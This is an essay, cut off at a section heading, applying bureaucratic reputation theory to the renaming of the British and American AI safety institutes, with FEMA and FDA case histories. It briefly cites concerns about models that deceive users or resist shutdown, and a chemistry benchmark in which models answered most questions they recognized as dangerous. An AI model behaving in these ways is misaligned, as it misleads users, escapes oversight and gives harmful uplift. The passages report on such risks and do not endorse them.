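# Bureaucratic reputation theory and the renaming of government AI safety institutes

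## AI safety institutes and the theory of agency reputation

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and develops better ways to test them. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and neither has "safety" in its name now. The British body became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in autumn 2026.

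Bureaucratic reputation theory is political science's main account of why public agencies care how outsiders see them. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, developed it from the history of American federal agencies. Its central idea is that an agency's power depends largely on what other people believe about it, so its officials work to protect those beliefs. Renaming an AI safety institute looks like an obvious example, unless the ministers and presidents who announced the new names also chose them without regard to what the institutes needed. In that case, the institutes were hardly managing their own reputations.

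### What the institutes do

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) treats the British, American and Japanese institutes, the last of which opened in February 2024, as a single type. All three were technical government bodies that dealt only with the safety of advanced AI and had no regulatory powers. They did research, helped to write standards, and brought governments, companies and scientists together. Most of this work contributed to evaluations, which are tests that put a model through many tasks to see what it can do in areas such as hacking, chemistry and biology.

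DualChem, which Scale AI published in October 2026 under a research agreement with the US center, is an example of an evaluation. It consists of 600 chemistry questions that have both harmless and harmful uses, such as how to synthesize a protein. The government chose the subject, and Scale built the test and kept the questions private so that no model could learn them in advance. Researchers wanted to measure "uplift", or how much a model helps a novice beyond what that person already knows, and to see how it behaves when a question could serve a bad purpose. Scale tested about 30 leading models. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), they generally got about half the questions right, the best got about two thirds, and models that recognized a question as potentially dangerous still answered it in most cases.

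The model for these bodies came from Britain. In April 2023 the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, named for the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many uses. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce by September and the AI Safety Institute in November, when Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The body had three names in about seven months, so readers should be careful not to read too much into a fourth. Araujo and colleagues suggest that governments wanted such institutes because existing departments could deal with AI in their own fields, but keeping up with the most capable models, which were changing very fast, required specialists. The two founding countries, Britain and the United States, gave their institutes very different resources. Britain committed about £100 million and hired dozens of researchers, while the American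 institute had $10 million and around a dozen staff in 2024.

Most of these bodies cannot make a company do anything. The main exception is the European Union's AI Office, which does much of what an institute does and also enforces the EU's AI Act. In Britain, ministers set up the institute without legislation. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of strains in AI governance, records that the institute cannot compel disclosure, require changes to a model or block a release. The US center works through voluntary agreements with developers, as SSTI, an American non-profit that follows science policy, noted when the center took its second name. The center also had no statute of its own in June 2026, when, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), a House committee advanced a bill to put it into law.

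An institute without a statutory basis depends more on its reputation than a statutory regulator does. Developers hand over unreleased models because they think cooperation is worthwhile, researchers join because they think the work matters, and ministers choose to keep funding it. Without a statute, the institute can also do little to resist a minister who wants to rename it.

### Safety, security and standards

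Engineers have long distinguished safety from security by whether anyone intends harm. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, apply this distinction to AI. A safe system avoids causing unintended harm, and a secure one withstands deliberate attack. They illustrate the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may garble it, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text. Bob repeats the computation, and if his number differs from hers, he knows that something went wrong. The checksum doesn't protect against Eve, who wants to change the message, because she can compute a new checksum to match her altered text. To detect her changes, Alice needs a code that nobody can produce without a secret key. Bob might receive the wrong text in both cases, but accidental and deliberate changes require different tools. A system can also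 have one property without the other. For example, a self-driving car may be safe in ordinary traffic but easy to hack.

Governments in 2023 used "safety" more widely than this. The declaration they signed at Bletchley referred to risks from "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control", which covers both halves of the distinction. Lin and colleagues observe that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* also counts malicious use under safety. The institutes started with this wider sense, in which safety means preventing harm from any cause, and security, meaning defence against an adversary, is one part of it. A move from "safety" to "security" then looks like a narrowing, because it drops the cases in which a system goes wrong without an adversary.

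The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) made that objection in the week of the British announcement. The Center, an American advocacy group, compared worrying only about misuse to worrying about an aeroplane's pilot but not the condition of the plane. Its examples of other risks were models that deceive their users or resist shutdown, and systems that might malfunction while running a power grid or water supply.

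The objection is fair if "security" has its traditional meaning, but that meaning has been broadening. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, includes under the term protecting model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), measuring how much models help with cyberattacks, and containing potentially malicious AI agents. Once an AI agent can count as the adversary, much of the work on loss of control fits under "security" after all. The agenda also notes that some people now extend the term to AI's role in national security strategy generally. A defence official and a researcher on loss of control can therefore both see their own subject in the name "AI Security Institute".

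The contrast between "safety" and "security" is also clearer in some languages than in others. The ordinary Chinese word *anquan* covers both. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), which proposes a way to sort out the Chinese terms, opens with the British renaming as its example of this difference between the two languages. Even in English, the institute's initials, AISI, stayed the same.

Unlike the other two words, "standards" does not refer to a harm. A standard is an agreed way to measure or build something, and it can serve safety, security or commercial convenience. Araujo and colleagues found that institutes' work ranges from voluntary procedures in Japan and the United States to European standards that feed into regulation. The US center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that specializes in this kind of work. NIST is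 taking public comments until February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring the uplift that AI gives its users. The guide's title uses "SI" where most people would write "AI". "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News (2026). The guide covers dangerous help from AI models, which is a safety subject by any definition, but an institute can do that work under the heading of standards without using the word "safety".

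### Carpenter's theory of reputation

Carpenter worked the theory out most fully in *Reputation and Power*, his 2010 history of the US Food and Drug Administration. Carpenter and Krause (2011) then restated it for government agencies in general in *Reputation and Public Administration*. By their definition, an organization's reputation is what a network of different audiences believes about it: what it can do, what it intends, what it has done in the past and what it is for. An audience is any group that watches the agency and whose beliefs matter to it, such as ministers, legislators, companies, scientists, the press or the agency's own staff. Maor (2016) reports in *Missing Areas in the Bureaucratic Reputation Framework* that scholars in the field do not dispute this definition.

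A reputation consists of beliefs, and these can be far from the facts, since most people who hold an opinion about an agency have never seen it at work. They judge it by whatever information reaches them, and its name is one of the few things that reaches nearly everyone. The agency's audiences also form a network in which they hear about it from each other, so an official cannot safely describe it one way to companies and another way to legislators.

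An agency's reputation gives it power through what Carpenter calls bureaucratic autonomy, the ability to get elected officials to defer to it or follow its lead. Politicians who overrule a trusted agency have to answer to everyone who trusts it, so they often defer to it. With more freedom and perhaps more money, the agency does more and gives people further reason to trust it. In a draft introduction to the book, Carpenter (2007) described power and reputation as reinforcing each other in this way. The agency also has to offer something that no other body in the country provides, or politicians can take the work elsewhere. For an AI institute, this could be testing unreleased models using classified knowledge of weapons or hacking, which a university cannot do and a company should not do.

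The beliefs fall under four headings, and an agency can do well under one while doing badly under another:

- *Performative reputation* is the belief that the agency can do its job competently. For an institute, this might come down to whether its testers finish before the model goes on sale, and whether they find anything the developer had missed.
- *Moral reputation* is the belief that it is honest and protects the people it is meant to serve. Would it warn the public about a model if the warning embarrassed a company or a minister?
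- *Procedural reputation* is the belief that it follows accepted rules, whatever it decides. Examples would be treating rival developers alike and publishing on a regular schedule.
- *Technical reputation* is the belief that it has the skill its work demands, apart from its results. Outsiders judge this mostly by who works there and what they publish.

Rimkutė's (2022) review of the research, *Reputation and bureaucratic politics*, adds that an agency's performative reputation also depends on whether audiences think it is vigorous enough, including whether it can make firms comply. An institute with only voluntary agreements is at a disadvantage in this respect, and probably has to rely more on its technical reputation.

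Improving one part of an agency's reputation tends to harm another, partly because time and money spent on one can't be spent on the other. A careful procedure takes weeks that a tester trying to finish before a product launch does not have. Some conflicts go beyond limited resources. An institute that publishes a damning report may improve its moral reputation with the public but lose the developer's cooperation, which it needs to perform at all. If it keeps the report private to preserve access, people will start to wonder whether it serves the public or the developer. Maor suggests that audiences may also trade these qualities off, so that learning how efficient an agency is makes them think less of its morals. The example is an agency that deports illegal immigrants. Nobody had properly tested the idea when Maor wrote, and it may not hold for agencies whose efficiency harms no one.

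The other difficulty is that audiences want different things, so hardly any decision pleases all of them. Carpenter and Krause argue that satisfying some usually means either upsetting others or being ambiguous. Ambiguity is attractive because each audience can read its own meaning into a vague phrase, whereas a precise statement of purpose gives it something definite to object to. Usage over the last few years shows that "security" is ambiguous in this way, and "standards" is perhaps even more so. The ambiguity lasts only until someone has to say what the word excludes. If a minister tells one audience that the institute will no longer work on some subject, the audience that cares about that subject will hear of it within the day.

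Reputation theory considers more groups than the usual accounts of bureaucracy do. Rimkutė contrasts it with theories that focus mainly on one group, whether political masters, the lobbying industry, or campaigners for the public good. Carpenter's advice for explaining a regulator was to "look at the audience, and look at the threats".

Carpenter's theory also differs from the way economists usually model reputation, where observers use a single signal to judge a single hidden trait. In the standard example, a shop owner threatens to fight any rival that opens nearby, and rivals try to judge whether the owner means it. Suppose they start with a 20% belief that the owner always fights, and think that any other owner would fight half the time. After seeing one fight, they should raise that belief to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one third. Every rival sees the same fight and updates in the same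 direction on the same scale. In Carpenter's theory there may be no common scale. The word "security" in an institute's name can persuade an intelligence official that the institute is serious, and persuade a researcher on algorithmic bias that it has lost interest in the public. Neither has misread the name, because they are judging different things about the institute.

Theories of blame avoidance are closer to reputation theory. They build on the observation that the public punishes losses more than it rewards gains, and they predict that officials will delegate risky decisions, stay vague and say little. Reputation theory allows for this behaviour, but it also predicts that agencies will seek credit, take on work they could have avoided, and sometimes accept blame from one audience to maintain their standing with another. An agency avoiding blame would drop a word from its name after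 a failure or in anticipation of one, whereas an agency cultivating its reputation might drop a word that had brought it no blame, because an audience it needed preferred a different one.

The theory has weaknesses that matter for agencies this young. Maor notes that researchers had not measured reputation directly and had mostly counted threats to it in the press, so claims about what an audience believes rest on indirect evidence. Maor also thinks Carpenter overestimates how long institutions last. Of the American agencies created between 1946 and 1997, 62% had been terminated, and changes in political control were one of the main causes. The Food and Drug Administration had decades to build its reputation, and it had a legal veto over new drugs. The institutes had about fifteen months between the Bletchley summit and the first renaming, and the government changed in both countries during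 that period. An agency probably could not have built much autonomy in that time.

### A worked example

A small calculation shows both the appeal of adding reputation up and what is wrong with doing so. All the numbers are invented. Suppose an institute has three audiences, and its leaders weight them by importance: 0.5 for ministers and security officials, 0.3 for AI companies, and 0.2 for safety researchers and the groups allied with them. Each audience rates the institute out of 100. A new name raises the first rating by 20 points, leaves the second where it was, and lowers the third by 30. The weighted change is

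0.5 × 20 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × (−30) = 10 − 6 = 4.

The total goes up by 4, and the new name looks like a modest success.

Now suppose the institute also recruits its technical staff from the third group, the researchers. Some of them leave and others decline to apply. A year later the tests are slower and shallower, and the first two audiences notice. If each of these audiences lowers its rating of the institute by *x* points, the total falls by 0.8*x*, so a 5-point drop cancels the whole gain. The weight of 0.2 reflected only the direct effect of the researchers' opinion, not the effect of their work on the other audiences' opinions.

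The sum has other problems. It gives the minister's rating a large weight, but if the minister can close the institute, the minister's confidence is better treated as a condition, because below some level the other ratings stop mattering. The sum also combines different kinds of belief. If the 20 points stand for a belief that the institute is competent and the 30 for a belief that it is honest, adding them assumes an agreement that nobody has made about how much competence should count relative to honesty.

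Carpenter and Krause warn against treating reputation as a single quantity for this sort of reason, and Carpenter's draft introduction calls a reputation "a complex, intangible, many-faced thing". Research on companies has been moving towards separate ratings for separate qualities, but Maor thinks researchers could still learn something about agencies from an overall measure. Such a measure could help in ranking many agencies, but to judge a single renaming it is more useful to know which audience changed its view of the institute, on what question, and what the institute had been getting from that audience.

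### Three explanations of a new name

Any of these name changes could have come about in at least three ways. On the reputation explanation, someone changed the name to keep or win credibility with audiences the agency depends on. On the command explanation, an elected or appointed official with authority over the agency (a political principal) imposed the change for their own reasons. On the task explanation, the name changed because the work did. Each explanation implies that the record should contain different evidence.

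| | Reputation | Command | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the name | The agency's leaders, or officials acting with its needs in mind | A minister or president, or their advisers; the agency may learn late | Whoever redrew the remit |
| When | When an audience it needs cools, or a new one becomes important | Soon after a change of government, or along with the principal's other rebrandings | With or after a visible change in the work |
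| For whom | Those who control access, money or survival | The principal's own supporters, or the principal | People who need to know what the body now does |
| Work | Much the same under a new description | Depends on what else the principal orders | Old projects end and new ones begin |
| Money and staff | Support holds or grows; people from the disappointed audience leave | Follow the principal's interest, which may fade | Shift towards the new specialisms |

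The work is the easiest of these to check, since institutes publish at least some of what they do. Scale and the American institute announced the agreement behind DualChem in February 2025, when the institute's name still included the word "safety". The agreement continued under the second name and produced its first test under the third. That is evidence against a pure task explanation, though it is a single project and others may have ended quietly. Some outsiders also saw continuity at the time of the 2025 change. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, spoke of "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in a statement that MacKenzie published for the group. The list of projects is better evidence than the statement, because an advocate who wants the mission to continue has some reason to say that it has.

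It is much harder to establish who chose the name. Ministers announce most things that happen in their departments, including ideas that came from below, so a minister's press release is weak evidence of who made the decision. An agency's own account is somewhat better evidence. In a presentation to its advisory committee, NIST (2025) attributed the first American change to the Commerce Secretary acting "under the direction of President Trump". This is not decisive, because an agency that had wanted the change would also have good reason to credit the President.

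The timing of a renaming is similarly hard to interpret. After an election, the new minister can order the change and is also the audience the agency most needs to win over, so a new name a few months into a new government fits the command and reputation explanations equally well. The institute's conduct before the announcement could help distinguish them. The evidence favours reputation if its leaders had already begun to describe its work in the new terms or to seek out the audience that the new name later pleased, and command if staff found out at the same time as the newspapers.

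In practice, the explanations probably combine. A minister may impose a name to protect the minister's own reputation, or because the agency has privately suggested that it would help. A name that started as a slogan can become a real change of task once managers begin to hire for it. *Position* (2026), a paper on how far testing can support claims about AI safety, considers the British and American renamings together with the titles of the international summits, which went from "Safety" to "Action" to "Impact". It finds that each change had an independent cause but that all of them moved away from checking for catastrophic risk before release as the main public theme. Several governments could have moved the same way for unrelated reasons, or in response to the same change in political mood.

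Even when a minister orders an institute to put "security" in its name, the institute's managers still have to decide which projects count as security, what to put in job advertisements, and how to explain the change to researchers who joined under the old name. Those decisions can be reputation management in Carpenter's full sense, regardless of who chose the name.

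## How older agencies gained and lost reputation

Carpenter's first full account of the theory, *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), compares American federal agencies in the decades around 1900. Some got Congress to adopt policies their own officials had devised, while others could not, even when the law initially gave them more freedom.

At the start of the period, the Post Office Department was mainly a source of jobs for party supporters. Its officials then sped up the mail by sorting it on moving trains, and its inspectors pursued people who mailed pornography and lottery tickets. The inspectors' work won over moral reformers, including prohibitionists, who came from both parties and most social classes. Politicians couldn't easily buy off such a broad movement or turn it against the department. Carpenter calls this kind of alliance a "coalition of esteem". Congress later approved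 postal officials' proposals for free delivery to farms, savings accounts at post offices and a parcel service, although bankers opposed the savings accounts and private carriers opposed the parcel service.

The Department of Agriculture built its alliances around scientists. Harvey Wiley, its chief chemist, campaigned for years against adulterated food with the support of women's clubs and doctors. Congress then passed the Pure Food and Drug Act in 1906 and put his bureau in charge of enforcing it. Gifford Pinchot, its chief forester, persuaded Congress in 1905 to move the national forests from the Interior Department to Agriculture.

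The Reclamation Service, which built dams and canals in the dry western states, had far more legal freedom. The Reclamation Act of 1902 funded it from sales of public land, so its engineers could choose projects and spend money without asking Congress every year. They took on too many projects, costs ran well past the estimates, and farmers on the irrigated land couldn't repay their debts. Few people outside the service were willing to defend it. Congress had army engineers review the service's projects in 1910 and took back control of its spending in 1914.

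The comparison suggests that a statute protects an agency only until legislators decide to change it, and that a good reputation makes them reluctant to do so. This argument risks being circular, because a historian who knows which agencies succeeded can usually find signs that people thought well of them. The Reclamation Service helps test it because the agency's legal powers and its reputation implied different outcomes, and the actual outcome matched its reputation.

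### Why the FDA waits

No company can sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Much of the FDA's reputation for using that power well comes from its handling of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept asking the company applying to sell it for more evidence in 1960 and 1961 and never approved the drug.

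Carpenter's work on the FDA starts from an asymmetry in decisions like Kelsey's. The agency can reject a good drug and still approve it later. If it approves a dangerous one, it can order the drug off the market, but the order publicly confirms its mistake. The patients stay injured, and doctors, legislators and reporters remember, so the agency can't get back the reputation it had before.

This makes approval a problem of when to stop looking. Each month of further study may reveal a danger, and each month also costs the agency something, because patients and companies are waiting. With invented numbers, suppose reviewers think there is a 10% chance that a drug is dangerous, that approving a dangerous drug would cost the agency 100 points of reputation, and that another month of study would catch a quarter of dangerous drugs. The month is then worth

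0.10 × 0.25 × 100 = 2.5 points.

If a month's delay means a loss of 2 points, the agency should wait. If that month turns up nothing, the chance of danger falls to 0.075 / 0.975, or about 7.7%, and a second month is worth only 1.9 points, so the agency approves. If newspapers are full of stories about people with the disease, and each month's delay means a loss of 3 points, the agency should approve at once. It should also approve at once if it could repair most of the damage by withdrawing the drug, because with a loss of 20 points instead of 100, the first month of study is worth only half a point.

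Carpenter tested the idea in *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval* (2002), using a duration model of 450 drugs that the FDA reviewed between 1977 and 2000. The model estimates how likely a drug is to win approval at each point in its review, given that it hasn't done so yet. The FDA approved drugs faster when the disease they treated got more press coverage, and also when a rich organization represented the patients. Newspapers write more about serious diseases, where the FDA has medical reasons to hurry, so the result depends on how well the study accounted for severity. But it fits the history of AIDS activism. Activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters in 1988 because people dying while a drug was under review had been much less visible than people harmed by a drug on sale.

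### FEMA's turn away from security

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) is the closest precedent for a safety body that acquires a security mission. President Carter created it in 1979 out of more than 100 disaster and civil-defence programmes. *Reputation and Federal Emergency Preparedness Agencies, 1948-2003* (2004), by the political scientist Patrick Roberts, traces its history through archives and interviews with 23 current and former senior staff and other people.

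FEMA first tried to become a security agency in the 1980s, and failed. Louis Giuffrida, its first director under President Reagan, wanted what one colleague called a "junior CIA or FBI". He asked the agency's lawyer whether he could rename it the Office of Civil Defense, but he couldn't because the name FEMA was in statute. He pursued the security mission anyway. FEMA drew up a secret plan that would have put it in charge of the country under martial law, and claimed a role in security for the 1984 Los Angeles Olympics. The Attorney General objected in writing, and Giuffrida resigned in 1985 after a federal investigation into alleged fraud and mismanagement. Carpenter's theory can explain the failure, since FEMA was courting an audience of security officials but could offer them nothing that the FBI didn't already do better.

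FEMA kept its security work, however, which took up about 38% of its staff and 27% of its budget around 1990, excluding the disaster relief fund, according to Roberts in *Private Choices, Public Harms*. The security work also interfered with disaster response. When Hurricane Andrew hit Florida in 1992, the national-security division controlled the satellite phones, and the hurricane team had to buy walkie-talkies at Radio Shack, as Roberts recounts in an essay for the Hoover Institution. A senator had called the staff "bureaucratic jackasses" after an earlier hurricane, and some members of Congress now wanted to abolish the agency.

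James Lee Witt, whom President Clinton appointed in 1993, rescued FEMA largely by cutting back its national-security role. He replaced the national-security division with a small office, moved more than 100 defence and security staff to other duties, and removed nearly 40% of the security clearances. That summer, the agency sent communications vehicles it had reserved for a national-security emergency to floods in the Midwest. Witt also spoke to the chairs of the 20 congressional committees with a stake in the agency and convinced sceptics that they could take credit for fast relief.

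Witt organized all this around the phrase "all hazards", which meant preferring plans and equipment that worked in any kind of disaster. In practice it meant floods, storms and earthquakes, because those happen most often. The phrase was ambiguous in the way Carpenter and Krause describe. Nobody could complain that it left out terrorism, although one longtime employee told Roberts that Witt had "reduced the importance of some hazards at the expense of others".

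Newspaper editorials that mentioned FEMA had been nearly all negative before the reorganization, but Roberts found that from 1995 to 2002 they were all positive or neutral. Part of the improvement came from increased spending. Presidents declared more disasters after 1993, including "snow emergencies" that earlier administrations had refused to pay for, and the aid went disproportionately to places that mattered in elections. Witt was also lucky that no catastrophic disaster struck in eight years. But he had made the agency better at its job, and it could now turn work down. The White House's counterterrorism chief couldn't persuade FEMA to do more about terrorism, and it declined to train local emergency crews for attacks with weapons of mass destruction. Accounts differ on how firm the refusal was. A former civil-defence official said he had asked Witt twice without success, while Witt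 said he had asked the Attorney General to give FEMA the training office and she had refused.

### What happened after 2001

President Bush's first FEMA director, Joe Allbaugh, wanted to move the agency back towards civil defence and counterterrorism. He cancelled Project Impact, which gave towns grants to prepare for disasters, just before an earthquake shook Seattle, a participant in the programme. The mayor said on national television that the programme was why the city had suffered so little damage. Congress restored the money that year.

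After the attacks of September 11, the pressure became much stronger. FEMA joined the new Department of Homeland Security in March 2003, and the White House asked for an entirely new national plan for responding to emergencies. The first draft treated natural disasters as one of five kinds of contingency and borrowed much of its vocabulary from law enforcement, including "prevention", which makes sense for a bombing but not for a tornado. State and local emergency managers hated it. The planners replaced the 53-page draft with an 11-page one that kept the existing "all hazards" procedures and added terrorism to them. In 2004, Roberts took this as evidence that a strong reputation lets an agency keep its mission even when its political superiors want a different one.

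Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005, and FEMA's response became a standard example of failure. By then the agency had lost much of what had made it good in the 1990s. Its director no longer reported to the president, and Witt had had to introduce the new director, Michael Brown, to members of Congress. Experienced staff had left. The Department of Homeland Security had moved preparedness grants into a separate office, despite Brown's warning that this would "fundamentally sever FEMA from its core functions". In 2004 officials had begun rehearsing for a severe hurricane in New Orleans, but a cut in FEMA's funding stopped the exercise before they had decided how to evacuate people or what to do if communications failed.

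Writers disagree about how much the security mission caused this decline. Democracy's *The Gathering Storm* dates it to the move into Homeland Security, which it argues blurred the agency's focus. Perrow (2005), in *Using Organizations*, made a similar argument in the month of the hurricane. He described organizations as tools that their masters can use for other ends, and argued that FEMA's ability to deal with disasters had decayed as its attention moved to terrorism. The Heritage Foundation compared FEMA's performance before and after the move and concluded that many of the complaints were unfounded. Roberts's Hoover Institution essay takes a position in between. It points out that badly built levees and late local evacuation orders would have led to heavy losses from Katrina under any director, and that grants for natural disasters and emergency preparedness grew slightly between 2001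 and 2005. It argues that the focus on terrorism did harm by taking up planners' attention, since cities had been writing plans for attacks and neglecting the ones for storms.

That last point matters for any institute with a new security remit, because its budget for the older work could hold steady or even rise while the people who know how to do that work spend their time on something else.

### Roberts's objection and a reply

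Roberts published a revised study, *FEMA and the Prospects for Reputation-Based Autonomy*, in the spring after Katrina. More pessimistic than the 2004 paper, it argued that reputation was a weak basis for autonomy. FEMA had been about as popular as a government agency can be, but within a few years it lost control of its mission and then lost its good reputation.

The 2004 paper contained a reason to expect this. Carpenter's postal officials had allies in churches and reform societies, which would still be there after an election. Fewer Americans now join such groups, and Roberts thought a modern agency had to get its support from a profession and politicians. Witt had the support of the emergency management profession, but he also depended heavily on a president he had known since Arkansas, and that kind of support ends when the president leaves office.

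One reply to Roberts is the narrower claim that a reputation protects an agency well against open attack but poorly against quiet changes. The attempts to end Project Impact and rewrite the national plan were visible, and people who valued the old FEMA stopped both. The damage came from a series of administrative changes that few people outside the field would have noticed at the time, such as a new reporting line, the transfer of a grants office and the loss of experienced staff. By the summer of 2005, the agency that had earned the reputation hardly existed any more.

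It is also hard to say what would have been a stronger basis for an agency's freedom than reputation. The Reclamation Service had its freedom in statute and lost it within twelve years. After Katrina, *Redirecting FEMA Toward Success* (2006), a report written to accompany a House bill, proposed that Congress require FEMA's director to have emergency management experience and to report directly to the president in major disasters. That September, Congress passed a law that required an experienced administrator and limited the Department of Homeland Security's power to remove FEMA's functions. It did so because FEMA's supporters could point to what the agency had done in the 1990s, so even the statutory protection depended partly on FEMA's earlier reputation.

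The reply doesn't fully answer the objection. If reputation doesn't protect an agency from quiet changes, a minister who wants to redirect it can make changes quietly. Reputations are also much easier to lose than to recover. WNYC Studios' *American Emergency*, a series about the movement to abolish FEMA, still treats Katrina as the disaster that people most associate with the agency and its "dismal reputation".

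### Names, coverage and survival

Witt said that he had made FEMA "a brand name". Teodoro and An took that idea literally and applied the marketing concept of brand equity, the extra value a product gets from its name, to government agencies. An agency's name, icons and images may similarly carry information about its competence. They ran a series of experiments in a national survey to measure how favourably Americans saw the brands of four federal agencies. The brands consistently raised support for federal management, but the effect depended on which party a person supported.

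This is the best direct evidence that an agency's name has value, and it concerns names that people already knew. It implies that an agency loses something by dropping a familiar name, and that a new name may please one party's voters and put off the other's. It doesn't measure the effects of an actual name change. An institute that most voters have never heard of may have little brand equity to lose with the general public, and its relevant audiences are too small and specialized to show up in a national survey.

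Other researchers have studied whether a good reputation stops governments from reorganizing or closing an agency. Boon, Wynen and colleagues (2021) point out, in an early draft of *A reputational perspective on structural reforms*, that researchers disagree about name changes, which some treat as a sign that an agency has ended and others as a sign that it has survived. In their review of older work, Boon and colleagues found that agencies with a basis in statute tend to last longer, and that parliamentary governments can reorganize more freely than American ones. New agencies may have some protection for about a decade, while the politicians who created them are still in office.

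Chen, Christensen and Ma (2023) were the first to apply reputation theory to the closing of agencies. They analyzed press coverage using Carpenter's four dimensions of reputation and argued that the amount of coverage matters more than whether it is favorable. In their view, even a scandal can help an agency survive, because an agency the public has heard of is harder to close without protest.

In the published version of *A reputational perspective on structural reforms*, Boon, Wynen and colleagues (2024) tested this on 14 public agencies in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, between 2000 and 2015. They collected every article in three newspapers that mentioned one of the agencies. Experts labelled 4,916 passages by whether the writer credited the agency, blamed it or did neither, and the researchers trained a language model on these labels to classify the rest. They then compared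 an agency's coverage over three years with its chance of a structural reform, such as a merger with another body, a new legal form or a move to a different ministry.

Coverage as such made no difference to the risk of reform, which goes against Chen, Christensen and Ma, and neither did positive coverage. Reform became more likely as the share of negative coverage rose from a low level, but the risk then unexpectedly fell, and was back near zero once about 20% of coverage was negative. Boon and colleagues suggest that people may get used to criticism of some agencies, such as tax offices, and stop seeing it as a reason to act. They also suggest that ministers may find it convenient to keep an unpopular agency at arm's length, where it can take the blame for them.

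The finding fits poorly with the theory, which implies that praise protects an agency. It is also fragile. Reforms occurred in 14% of the yearly observations, so the whole curve depends on about 30 reforms at most. All the agencies were prominent enough to get regular coverage, which may be why more of it made no difference. A scandal could also cause both the bad press and the reform. The paper is inconsistent about whether a change of government made reform more or less likely, which is the question most relevant to the AI institutes. A new name on its own did not count as a reform.

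Reputation may also affect how an agency works internally. In *Do reputational threats influence the rigidity of US agencies?*, Boon, Wynen and Verhoest (2023) followed 34 American agencies from 1998 to 2010. When an agency's reputation got worse, it became more rigid, giving staff less say in decisions and less room to try things. Agencies also became more rigid when their reputation fluctuated a lot, even if it was improving overall. Managers who feel threatened probably tighten control where they still can. Researchers who could earn more at an AI company may be especially unwilling to accept these limits.

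### What applies to a young research institute

Much of this history concerns organizations very different from an AI institute. The Post Office had a branch in nearly every town. FEMA had about 3,000 staff, and television coverage of its successes named the places that were grateful for its help. If an AI institute finds a dangerous flaw before release and gets the developer to fix it, the harm never happens, so the public has nothing to see. The institute has no equivalent of the mayor of Seattle to give it credit. It might persuade a developer to say publicly that the testing was useful, but the developer has its own reasons for saying so.

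The British and American AI safety institutes had little of the protection that new agencies get from their founders, because the governments that founded them had both left office before the first renaming. Britain's parliamentary system made reorganization even easier there.

The FDA's asymmetry also applies to AI safety institutes, in a weaker form. The public may hold an institute responsible for models that go on sale, even though it doesn't approve them and so in theory isn't responsible. If a developer announces that government experts tested its model and the model then helps someone carry out an attack, the institute will share the blame, and it can't withdraw the test. An institute has less power to wait than the FDA because the developer decides the release date. It can protect itself only by being careful about what it lets developers say or by publishing its own results, and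 if it publishes, the developer may deny it access to the next model.

The role of a profession is probably the lesson that carries over best to AI safety institutes. Local emergency managers could read a draft plan, see what was wrong with it and get it changed. AI researchers outside government could do the same for an institute, since they can judge its reports and many of them might work there. Their field is younger and less organized than emergency management was in 2003, and many of them work for the companies whose models the institutes test. Even so, they are the audience most likely to notice a quiet change, such as a team that stops publishing or a job that stays vacant.

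FEMA is an imperfect guide to renaming because it kept its name throughout. The law stopped Giuffrida from changing the name, but the agency's mission still changed twice. When Witt was dismantling the civil-defence programmes in 1993, a Defense Department official wrote to the agency that "the relevant question is not whether we save the name civil defense". The official wanted to know which preparations the government was still committed to making, and who would authorize and pay for them.

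## How Britain's Safety Institute became the Security Institute in 2025

The British institute is nearly the reverse of FEMA. It had four names in 22 months, but most of its research topics stayed the same from the second name onwards.

### The first three names

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, and safety was only part of its job. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, ministers also wanted the £100 million to speed up Britain's own work on large models like the one behind ChatGPT. Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur, became chair in June and reported to both the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. He found that the department had one researcher with experience of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models.

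The Taskforce announced its second name itself, in its first progress report on 7 September. The report attributed the change to "potentially significant frontier risks", and gave hacking and biology as examples (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). The government gave Parliament much the same explanation twelve days later (UK Parliament, *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update*, 2023). The progress report also introduced an advisory board of seven people. Three came from national security: the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency; the deputy national security adviser; and the chief scientific adviser for national security. Two others, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, were prominent AI researchers. At about the same time as the security officials joined, the Taskforce also brought in people who studied AI's social effects, including the founders of the Collective Intelligence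 Project, a non-profit, to develop "social evaluations".

Sunak promised an AI Safety Institute on 26 October, in the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), and launched it on 2 November. The task changed along with this third name. The institute kept the Taskforce's safety research, while the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology took over the rest of the Taskforce's work, which was finding uses for AI in public services and building up British capabilities.

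The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding policy paper, put both safety and security within the institute's scope. It used "safety" in the same wide sense as the Bletchley declaration, but used "security" to mean only protecting AI systems from attackers. By those definitions, nearly all of the institute's later work counted as safety, including its tests of whether a model could help someone make a chemical weapon. When ministers chose the word "security" in 2025, they used it much more broadly, to mean the security of the country and its people.

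### From Paris to Munich

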